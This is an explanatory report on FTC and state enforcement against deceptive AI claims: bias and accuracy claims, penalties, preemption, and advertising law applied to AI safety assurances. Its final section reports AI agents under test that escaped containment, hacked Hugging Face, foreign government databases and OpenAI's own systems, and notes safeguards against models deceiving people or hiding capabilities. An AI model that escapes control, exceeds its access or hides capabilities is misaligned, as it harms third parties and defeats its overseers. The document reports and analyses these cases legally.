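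Sayyed would limit the theory to things that can be verified, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the promised sources. He would exclude the viewpoint and persuasiveness of advice and creative work. This would remove most of the political disputes that seem to have prompted the draft, but the FTC could prove the cases that remained.

### Less bias can mean more accuracy

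The FTC predicts that companies will suppress accuracy for the sake of "so-called 'equity'" and hide the loss. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that this prediction contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems.

ZwillGen gives facial recognition as an example. Early systems learned mainly from white men's faces and worked badly for other people, and broader training data made them more accurate overall. ZwillGen overstates this by saying that the technology now works equally well across demographics, as NIST still finds large differences in false matches. But it is right that reducing bias can improve accuracy, because a system that stops confusing older women with one another makes fewer mistakes.

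Adjusting a tool can also make it less accurate. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 defendants, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend, and a perfect tool would flag exactly those people. If the developer made it flag 350 people in each group to equalize selection rates, it would miss 150 reoffenders in group A and wrongly flag 150 people in group B. Its accuracy would fall from 100% to 85%. No real tool is perfect, so an actual adjustment could raise or lower accuracy. The FTC would have to measure the effect in each case, but the draft largely assumes it.

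### The First Amendment

Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC cannot constitutionally hold AI companies to promises of political neutrality. The FTC may police commercial speech, which proposes a transaction, but they regard most chatbot answers as the developer's noncommercial speech. They also argue that the FTC cannot enforce a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned a Texas law on social media, the Supreme Court said that the government may not "decide what counts as the right balance of private expression".

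Sayyed is more cautious. He notes that the Supreme Court did not decide in *Moody* whether training an AI model is a protected editorial choice, and that Justice Amy Coney Barrett flagged the question as open. He also sees a constitutional risk in the FTC's choice of examples, which all concern left-wing aims, while the exemptions cover aims such as cybersecurity. Undisclosed safety rules also steer users away from what they wanted. If the FTC objects to only some hidden aims, a court may suspect that it objects to the politics and not to the secrecy.

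An FTC case that Szóka and colleagues discuss suggests where the limit may lie. Agora Financial sold a book with a program for treating diabetes. In 2020 a federal court refused to judge whether the program worked, because Agora was selling a book and not a medical treatment. But the court found two advertising claims actionable. Agora said the program had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it was about diet. It also said the program was "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, although no test of that claim existed.

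The court could check the statement about diet by reading the book. It could likewise check a promise such as "we never instruct our chatbot to favor a party" by reading the instructions. "Our chatbot is balanced" is closer to Fox's slogan. Szóka and colleagues are therefore right about broad claims of objectivity, but their argument is weaker against specific claims about what a company did.

They also object to the remedy. The government can require sellers to disclose plain facts, but not to take its side on a controversial subject. A company might have to say "We adjust scores to reduce differences between groups." Requiring it to say "This system is not designed to give the best answer possible" would be much harder to justify, since its developers may believe the adjustment improves the answers.

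Szóka and colleagues would leave the problem to the market, because people can put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers. Such comparisons work for a ranking of presidents, but less well for an omission that no user notices or that all the products share.

### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The state has since replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which Moriarty says relies on existing federal and state civil rights laws to define discrimination. The FTC still objects because developers can be liable for discriminatory outcomes that their customers cause, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026).

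The FTC reasons that a developer might make its system less accurate to avoid this liability and not disclose the change. It writes that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, and federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

But the FTC's account doesn't show that Colorado requires anyone to deceive. A hiring vendor could adjust its software to comply with the state law and tell its customers, which the draft treats as a cure. Sayyed and Moriarty both conclude that a company can obey both Colorado's law and Section 5. The remaining argument is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of Section 5. Ferguson called this type of argument "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty notes that the draft carefully avoids saying that any existing law is preempted.

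The FTC's reasoning is also too broad. Federal employment law already gives companies a reason to avoid discriminatory outcomes, so if that incentive led to deception in Colorado, it would do so in every other state.

PPC Land's headline *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* overstates the likely effect, since a nonbinding statement cannot force a state to change anything. The statement could still make companies nervous, and the Justice Department might cite it in court. In *Public Comment re*, a filing from the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) warn that replacing many regulators with one solves little if the result still burdens innovation and expression.

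### Ferguson in 2024 and 2026

In the IntelliVision case, Ferguson refused to choose an official definition of bias. The 2026 draft comes closer to one. In a footnote, the FTC admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw" but says a system is biased if it is forced to put a single ideological objective above everything else.

Both positions have the same legal basis, that a seller must live up to what reasonable buyers understood. But in 2024 Ferguson held IntelliVision to the possible meanings of its own words, while in the draft the FTC attributes a promise to a whole industry and supplies most of the promise's meaning itself.

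The difference matters for a vendor that advertises "unbiased hiring decisions". Under Ferguson's 2024 reasoning, it may have to show that its software selects men and women at equal rates, if some employers reasonably understand the claim that way. If it adjusts the scores to achieve this and they become less accurate, it risks a charge of steering under the 2026 draft. The vendor can satisfy both positions, but only by stating which kind of fairness it chose and how much that choice reduces accuracy.

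Ferguson's earlier view of chatbots is harder to reconcile with the draft. Moriarty recalls that Ferguson dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. Ferguson argued that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, but three states have since accused Snap of falsely presenting My AI as safe for teenagers, a more ordinary deception claim than any in the draft. If the federal complaint was similar, Ferguson now supports a much broader theory than the one he rejected.

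### How developers and researchers measure political bias

Early researchers often gave chatbots political questionnaires written for people. The results were unreliable because a model forced to pick "agree" or "disagree" may answer differently when it can write freely or when someone rewords the question. Newer tests use requests more like those real users make.

OpenAI described its test in October 2025. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI model then graded the answers for five faults:

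- stating political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated from a sample of real use that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias.

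That last figure sounds better than it is because most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that compares how a model responds to opposite political requests. In a typical pair, one request is for an essay arguing that the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the other is for an essay arguing the same about the Republican approach. A model fails if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few grudging lines for the other. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics and had its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade the results.

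| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Gaps of a point or two mean little, because the margin of error on the difference between two models near 95% would be about 1.6 percentage points even if all 1,350 pairs were independent. The companies have since replaced these models, so the table is more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to current products.

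In a May 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, about 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. They saw a left-wing slant in most models, and even Democrats often did. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic don't contradict these findings, because a chatbot can treat opposite requests alike and still sound left-wing when it answers an open question.

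### Could such a test support an advertisement?

If a company advertises its chatbot as "politically neutral" without explaining what that means, these tests will probably not be enough to support the claim. Some users will take the phrase to mean that the developer gave the chatbot no political instructions, others that it treats both sides alike, and others that its answers have no noticeable slant. Under Ferguson's 2024 reasoning, the company would need evidence for each reasonable meaning, and a good score on Anthropic's test supports only one of them.

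Some meanings of neutrality also conflict with accuracy. A chatbot that wrote equally convincing essays for and against the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election would do well on a test of equal treatment. But it would mislead a user who asked what happened if it gave both positions equal weight. An accurate answer may strike some users as partisan, so a survey of perceived slant cannot by itself show that a chatbot is wrong. The proposed federal contract clause calls for both truthfulness and neutrality but does not specify what a contractor should do when they conflict.

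A narrower advertisement could work if it named the version, described the test and reported that the chatbot treated opposite requests even-handedly in 94% of pairs. The advertisement should also say who graded the responses, especially if the developer's own model did. Anthropic checked its grader against other models, including one from OpenAI, and got broadly similar results. For an advertisement, it would be better if people from both political parties graded a sample without knowing which model wrote each response.

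The best way to check a company's claim that it gave no partisan instructions is to read the instructions, along with the training guidelines and a log of who changed them. The log matters because a developer can change a chatbot's instructions in minutes, as someone at xAI did.

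## Do the penalties deter false claims?

Workado had to stop advertising 98% accuracy but kept the subscription fees it had collected. IntelliVision paid nothing either. Another company considering a similar claim might conclude that the worst likely outcome is having to delete it, which has been roughly true in the FTC's cases about accuracy and bias so far. Sellers who promised that AI would make their customers rich have faced large judgments, though some paid very little of what they owed.

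### What an FTC order does

Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company based in Atlanta, sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. It told them that AI picked up relevant conversations through people's phones, televisions and smart speakers, then aimed ads at those people, who had opted in. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Cox counted people as having opted in if they had accepted apps' terms of service. The FTC added that the service would have been illegal even if it had worked as advertised, because accepting such terms is not consent to eavesdropping at home.

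The three companies settled in May 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, all for refunds to Cox's customers. The orders against the companies became final in August and last 20 years.

The orders mainly prohibit false statements about the companies' marketing services, which the law already prohibited. They also add supervision. According to PPC Land, the companies must file sworn reports, keep any evidence that contradicts a claim the orders cover, and produce records within 10 days of an FTC request. FTC staff may also pose as customers. Each later violation can carry a penalty of up to $53,088.

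The penalty for violating an FTC order can be large. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019, and Twitter $150 million in 2022, over alleged violations of earlier FTC privacy orders that had carried no fine.

An FTC order does not bind competitors. If another marketing firm starts selling a fake listening service, the FTC has to open a new case. As a partial exception, the FTC can seek fines from a company that engages in a practice it knows the agency has already found deceptive in a contested administrative proceeding. Settlements and ordinary court judgments do not count, so the FTC cannot use its AI cases so far to seek these fines.

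Older FTC decisions might support penalties. In 2023 the FTC notified nearly 700 companies, mainly sellers of medicines and supplements, that it had already found unsupported product claims deceptive. It could send the same notice to AI companies. But a court might doubt that a software vendor can learn from old cases about other products how much evidence it needs before saying "unbiased".

### Why a first violation is cheap

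The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. For decades, it could still obtain refunds for customers by suing in federal court under a provision that allows permanent injunctions. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lending business that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the provision lets courts stop future conduct but not order the return of money. The FTC said it had used the provision to return $11.2 billion to nearly 10 million people in the previous five years.

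The FTC still has two main ways to get refunds. If a company breaks one of the agency's specific rules, such as those on telemarketing or the sale of business opportunities, the FTC can ask a federal court directly for refunds and sometimes fines. If the company breaks only Section 5, the process is slower. The FTC must first obtain a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then file a second case in federal court, according to *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper.

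In that second case, the FTC also has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It could probably have met this standard against Cox, which allegedly sold a service that did not exist. It would have much more trouble with a vendor that sincerely believed its hiring software was unbiased. That vendor would still have violated the law, but it may well be able to keep the money.

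In March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's in-house order against Intuit over its TurboTax advertising and questioned the agency's power to judge deceptive advertising cases itself. If other courts agree, the FTC could lose the first step of the slower process, which it needs to get refunds under Section 5 alone. Companies would then have less reason to do as Cox did and offer money in a settlement.

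### Growth Cave and Air AI

Growth Cave sold people online businesses to run for a profit. It promised that an AI program called GrowthBox would do almost all the work of creating and running an online course. But users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages to potential customers, according to the FTC's complaint as quoted in DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026).

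The FTC estimated that consumers lost nearly $50 million. In January 2026 it announced settlements that permanently ban the co-chief executives, Lucas Lee-Tyson and Osmany Batte, from selling business opportunities. Each order includes a judgment of $48,597,538, partly suspended because the defendants cannot pay in full. Lee-Tyson has to sell a multimillion-dollar house, and Batte has to sell a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari.

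Air AI sold business coaching, licenses to resell its services, and "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace customer service staff. The FTC alleged that buyers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. Some customers reportedly lost as much as $250,000 (DLA Piper, 2025).

The March 2026 settlement includes a judgment of $18 million, but the operators have to pay only $50,000, according to the FTC. That is less than 0.3% of the judgment and a fifth of what one customer reportedly lost. The reduction depends on the operators' sworn statements about their finances, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

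A larger judgment would not have produced more money if the operators had none left. For people like these, the ban on selling business opportunities may matter more than the payment. But the ban does not return the customers' money, and someone planning a similar scheme may notice that these operators had to pay only $50,000.

### Where the large sums go

The table lists the main FTC cases since 2024 that involved claims about AI, plus Rytr, whose order the FTC has since set aside.

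| Company | Main claim or allegation | Judgment or settlement | Amount payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth Cave | Earnings from a largely automated business | $48.6 million | Proceeds of a house, cars and accounts, plus $78,000 from others |
| Click Profit | Earnings from AI-run online stores | Over $20 million | Unclear |
| Air AI | Earnings and AI customer service | $18 million | $50,000 |
| FBA Machine | Earnings from AI-run online stores | $15.7 million | Part of the judgment |
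| NGL Labs | AI that filters out bullying | $5 million | $5 million |
| accessiBe | AI that makes any website accessible | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cox and two partners | AI that listens to conversations | $930,000 | $930,000 |
| DoNotPay | "Robot lawyer" | $193,000 | $193,000 |
| Evolv | Weapons detection | No payment | None, but some schools could cancel contracts |
| IntelliVision | No gender or racial bias | No payment | None |
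| Workado | 98% accuracy | No payment | None |
| Rytr | Tool that could write fake reviews | No payment | None |

The Click Profit figure comes from *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025), a review by the law firm Benesch, and the FBA Machine figure comes from DiResta. Two more cases about online stores, against Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders, ended in 2025. The owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders had to hand over assets for refunds and, like Growth Cave's executives, may no longer sell business opportunities.

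The four largest judgments all involve promises of earnings, while the companies that made claims about accuracy, bias and weapons detection paid nothing. One reason is that the FTC has specific rules on business opportunities and telemarketing, and Air AI allegedly broke both. NGL Labs, the maker of an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, also fits this explanation even though it was not selling a way to make money, because the case included charges under specific laws on children's data and online subscriptions.

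Losses are also easier to calculate when the product is nearly worthless. If someone pays $30,000 for an online store that earns nothing, the loss is about $30,000. The losses of IntelliVision's customers are much harder to calculate, because their scanners did open doors. Estimating how much less they would have paid for a scanner without the promise of "zero" bias would require a survey or sales data.

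The pattern is weaker for the amounts companies actually have to pay. accessiBe agreed to pay 20 times as much as Air AI's operators, and Cox's share alone was almost 18 times as much. accessiBe and Cox were both solvent businesses that made a specific claim about what their product did. A similar company that makes a false claim about AI could therefore expect to pay around $1 million if the FTC can show that its customers got little of what they paid for. If the product works but the claim about its error rate is wrong, the payment would probably be closer to zero.

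### Why the FTC set aside the Rytr order

Rytr's writing assistant could draft emails, blog posts and customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The agency charged Rytr with unfairness and with giving others the means to deceive consumers. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented.

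A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency reversed itself. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that supplying the means to deceive breaks the law in at least three situations: when the supplier provides deceptive marketing material, when the product is inherently deceptive, and when the supplier knows or should know that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC concluded that the complaint against Rytr, which did not allege that anyone had published the reviews, fit none of these situations.

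Ferguson pointed out that the FTC's old theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and word processors, which is a strong argument against the complaint as written. But subscribers who generate thousands of reviews have probably not tried thousands of products. The FTC could have investigated whether Rytr knew what those subscribers were doing, but it ended the case instead, with Rytr's consent.

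The decision makes it less risky to sell a general-purpose tool that customers might misuse, but it did not change the law for companies that make false claims about their own products. The FTC wrote that it would continue to hold such companies accountable and cited DoNotPay as an example. The agency also still treats supplying others with the means to deceive as a violation. Five months later, it brought that charge against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, which had allegedly given Cox misleading sales material.

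The reversal may still weaken other orders. According to Inside Privacy, it was the FTC's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Under that plan, the agency is to review all its final orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Rytr's 20-year order lasted about one year. IntelliVision could ask the FTC to reverse its order too, though it would have to persuade a chairman who voted for it.

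### A commission under presidential control

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these, saying their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

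In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the restriction on removing FTC commissioners. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it investigates companies, writes binding rules and files lawsuits, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who do this. The Court also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners. Supporters can say that voters now know whom to blame for the agency's choices.

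Two days after the ruling, the FTC published its draft statement on accuracy in AI. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, observes that the draft closely follows the administration's wider AI agenda. The ruling alone cannot have caused this, because Trump had ordered the statement the previous December and the agency had already set aside Rytr's order. But the ruling confirmed that the president can fire a commissioner who resists such an instruction.

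For now the FTC has two commissioners, both Republicans, and three empty seats. In November, the president nominated Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work, for one of the empty seats (Godoy, 2026, *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*). The Senate held a hearing on December 1, as the administration hurried to fill posts before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

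Presidential control of the FTC probably matters little for blatant fraud. The agency sued sellers of AI business schemes under both Biden and Trump, and Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, finds that scrutiny of misleading AI claims has, if anything, intensified. Presidential control matters more for claims about bias, because the two parties disagree about what counts as bias. In Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, lawyers at Wiley expect enforcement to respond more to changes of administration. A vendor could then bet that the next president's FTC will lose interest in its claim, or fear being targeted for its politics, and neither would give it much reason to test its software.

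### What other authorities can charge

State attorneys general do not depend on the FTC Act, so the *AMG Capital* decision does not limit them. Many can seek both refunds and fines for a first violation. Suppose a software company has yearly revenue of $500 million worldwide, including $100 million in the EU countries where it ran a misleading ad, and 20,000 customers in each of the American states below. If each customer counts as one violation, the maximum fines would be:

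| Authority | Limit for a first violation | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, under Section 5 alone | No fine | $0 |
| California, under its unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | $50 million |
| Texas | $10,000 per violation | $200 million |
| EU countries acting together | At least 4% of revenue in those countries | At least $4 million |
| United Kingdom | 10% of worldwide revenue | $50 million |

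Some EU countries may allow fines above 4%. State penalties depend on how a court counts violations, which could be per customer, per advertisement or in some other way. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

Authorities often settle for much less than the maximum penalty. Texas could have sought fines from Pieces over its advertised hallucination rate but took none, and Italy closed its three chatbot cases without a fine. A high maximum still helps an authority in negotiations, because the company risks a large fine if it refuses to settle. The FTC lacks this advantage when a vendor has broken only Section 5.

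### Do other companies change their behavior?

Suppose a false claim earns a vendor an extra $1 million and an authority has a 1 in 20 chance of bringing a case. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make the claim unprofitable on average. Refunds alone cannot do that, since they take back at most what customers paid, and only from the sellers who get caught. The actual chance of a case is unknown, but DLA Piper counted only 13 FTC cases on AI washing between 2024 and May 2026.

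A case also brings legal fees and bad publicity. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1981 that companies' share prices fell substantially after the FTC challenged their advertising, although its orders rarely involved fines at the time. This could deter a listed company like Evolv, but it would have less effect on a small private firm whose customers never hear about the case.

Raymond Sauer and Keith Leffler studied the FTC's substantiation program in 1990 and concluded that it had made advertising more credible. This is encouraging, but they inferred it from changes in advertising patterns after 1971 and did not count false claims.

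FTC staff found obviously false claims in almost half of the weight-loss ads they examined from 2001, but in only 15% of those from 2004. Between those years, the agency brought lawsuits and gave newspapers, magazines and broadcasters a list of seven claims that could not be true, asking them to reject ads that made any of those claims. The survey doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the list and how much to the lawsuits. Still, it suggests that app stores and advertising platforms could reduce false claims about AI at little expense by refusing claims such as "100% unbiased" unless the seller names a test.

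Research on pollution gives a reason to doubt that orders without a payment deter false claims. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation for imposing fines, which also influenced mills that had not been fined. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. The comparison with AI is loose, because mills regularly report their discharges to regulators, while nobody routinely collects the error rates of hiring software.

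Customers can sometimes check a company's claims themselves. Jonathan Zinman and Eric Zitzewitz (2016) found that ski resorts overstated fresh snowfall on weekends, when they had more to gain from exaggerating. The exaggeration fell sharply after a phone app let skiers post their own reports from the slopes. A rejected job applicant cannot check whether hiring software is unbiased in the same way, because the applicant cannot see how it scored everyone else.

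None of these studies concerns AI. A researcher could start with AI-text detectors and use archived websites to count how many sellers advertised accuracy above 95% before and after the FTC announced the Workado case in April 2025. The researcher would need to compare any change with that for similar software the FTC had not acted against, because the detectors may have improved in the meantime.

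## Can advertising law discipline claims that advanced AI is safe?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and of misleading people by assuring them that it kept such tests under control.

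IntelliVision and Workado made claims about products that customers could buy and try. OpenAI's alleged assurances concern how it handles experimental models inside its research network, which outsiders cannot inspect. If deception law applies to such assurances, it could help police how companies develop advanced AI as well as how they sell it.

### What California says OpenAI promised

The table shows the main contrasts in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

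| OpenAI's assurance, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It missed or ignored warning signs for weeks, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face |
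| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed safeguards while training models and experimenting with them |

The last contrast is the weakest. A developer cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try, so removing some safeguards for a test may be sensible, as long as the test environment is secure. The claim about oversight looks more vulnerable, because whether a company watches its tests constantly is a matter of fact. If OpenAI learned of the attack only because another company told it, many readers would feel misled.

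Bonta mostly paraphrases OpenAI's assurances in the introduction to the complaint. The court will need the company's exact words, and will want to know when it published them and for whom. The wording matters because "robust monitoring" is much harder to disprove than "we watch every test."

The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. Eighty losses would be 8% of 1,000 tests but less than 0.01% of a million. But even rare failures, if serious, may make a promise of strict control misleading. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

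In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responds that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He adds that since the attack, OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions.

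Those steps may help OpenAI persuade a judge that a strict court order is unnecessary. They are not a defense to the charge of deception, which depends on what the company told people before the attack. The fact that other labs have the same problem doesn't help much either, since a company can still overstate its control over it.

### Why the case is not simply about false advertising

In the complaint, Bonta relies on California's unfair competition law and a section of the civil code about public nuisances. California also has a separate false advertising statute, which covers statements that a business makes to sell something and that it knew or should have known were untrue or misleading. The complaint's cover page does not cite that statute.

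The unfair competition law also covers misleading advertising, along with any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. A violation of almost any other law can count as "unlawful." An "unfair" practice need not involve a statement, so Bonta could argue that testing a dangerous model carelessly is unfair even if OpenAI had never mentioned its tests. If the judge finds OpenAI's assurances too vague, Bonta still has a case about the company's conduct.

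The law also reaches statements outside ordinary advertisements. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed a suit against Nike over press releases and letters that defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court treated them as commercial speech because Nike was making factual statements about its own operations to an audience that included customers. An AI developer's blog post about how it tests its models looks similar. But the vote was four to three and the parties settled before trial, so OpenAI will probably argue that its safety reports contribute to public debate.

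A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with health, safety or property that affects many people at once, such as pollution of a town's water. The state does not have to show that anyone made a false statement, and the people affected need not be customers. A nuisance claim therefore suits Bonta's main complaint in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

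Marketing can matter in a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against three companies for promoting lead paint for use in homes even though they knew it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million. But lead paint was already on the walls of particular houses, whereas much of the danger Bonta describes would come from tests that OpenAI has not yet run. A court may hesitate to treat such a risk as a nuisance.

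According to Boone, Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties.

### Two laws written for safety claims

California has had a more specific law since January 2026. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and may not mislead people about whether they follow it.

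Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a listed type of event, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The law could therefore cover a claim about how a company contains models that can hack, but it would not cover a claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers.

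The ban exempts statements that a developer made "in good faith" and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so sincerely believing a claim without checking it is not enough. The exception does protect a developer that ran sensible tests and reported them honestly, even if its claim turns out to be wrong. Under Section 5, by contrast, a false claim is deceptive even if the seller had good evidence for it.

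New York has copied most of this, including the ban and the exception, which appear nearly word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | California unfair competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Catastrophic risk and the developer's own framework | The same | Anything likely to deceive the public |
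| Good-faith exception | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $2,500 |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, local prosecutors, people who lost money |

Both states reduced their penalties late in the process. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million. In California, late amendments cut the limit from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

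The penalty clause in SB 53 also covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model may not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 itself sets no fine for doing so.

The older unfair competition law could cost OpenAI much more. The maximum penalty would exceed $1 million if there were more than 400 violations, and a court that counted each Californian customer as a violation would find far more than 400.

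No public enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed so far. The nearest thing is an accusation against OpenAI by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or hiding what they can do, and that the Midas Project saw no sign of these safeguards before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

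SB 53's good-faith exception covers what a developer says about its framework, but not whether it follows the framework. If OpenAI broke its own rules because it honestly misread them, it might be excused for saying it had complied and still owe a penalty for not complying. A court would first have to decide what the ambiguous sentence meant, and a company that writes its own rules has some reason to leave them unclear.

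### Lawsuits over chatbot safety

Consumer suits over chatbots involve more familiar deception claims than Bonta's because they concern a product people use. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten charges, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for public nuisance. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office is also trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

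Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of designing it to be so agreeable that users trust it too much (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack, and that "no system can be perfect".

The states are following an approach they first used against social media companies. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that this approach has yielded $942 million from Meta. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. These sums are far larger than anything the FTC has obtained over claims about AI, but they concern harm to children on social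 media, which states can already document, unlike a catastrophe caused by AI.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In an important early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including one under the state's deceptive practices law. That claim concerned, among other things, chatbots that allegedly presented themselves as real people. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish whether the company had deceived anyone.

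In September 2026, the FTC's chairman warned AI companies that responsibility for "rogue" AI lies with the people who operate it, not with the tool (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). By that reasoning, a developer could not excuse a broken promise by blaming its AI agents. But the warning creates no new duties. The FTC would still have to show that the company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, and it generally could not fine the company for a first violation.

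### Four kinds of safety claim

Whether a claim is deceptive depends on what a reasonable reader understands it to mean, whether that meaning matters, and whether it is true and supported. This test is much easier to apply to some safety claims than to others.

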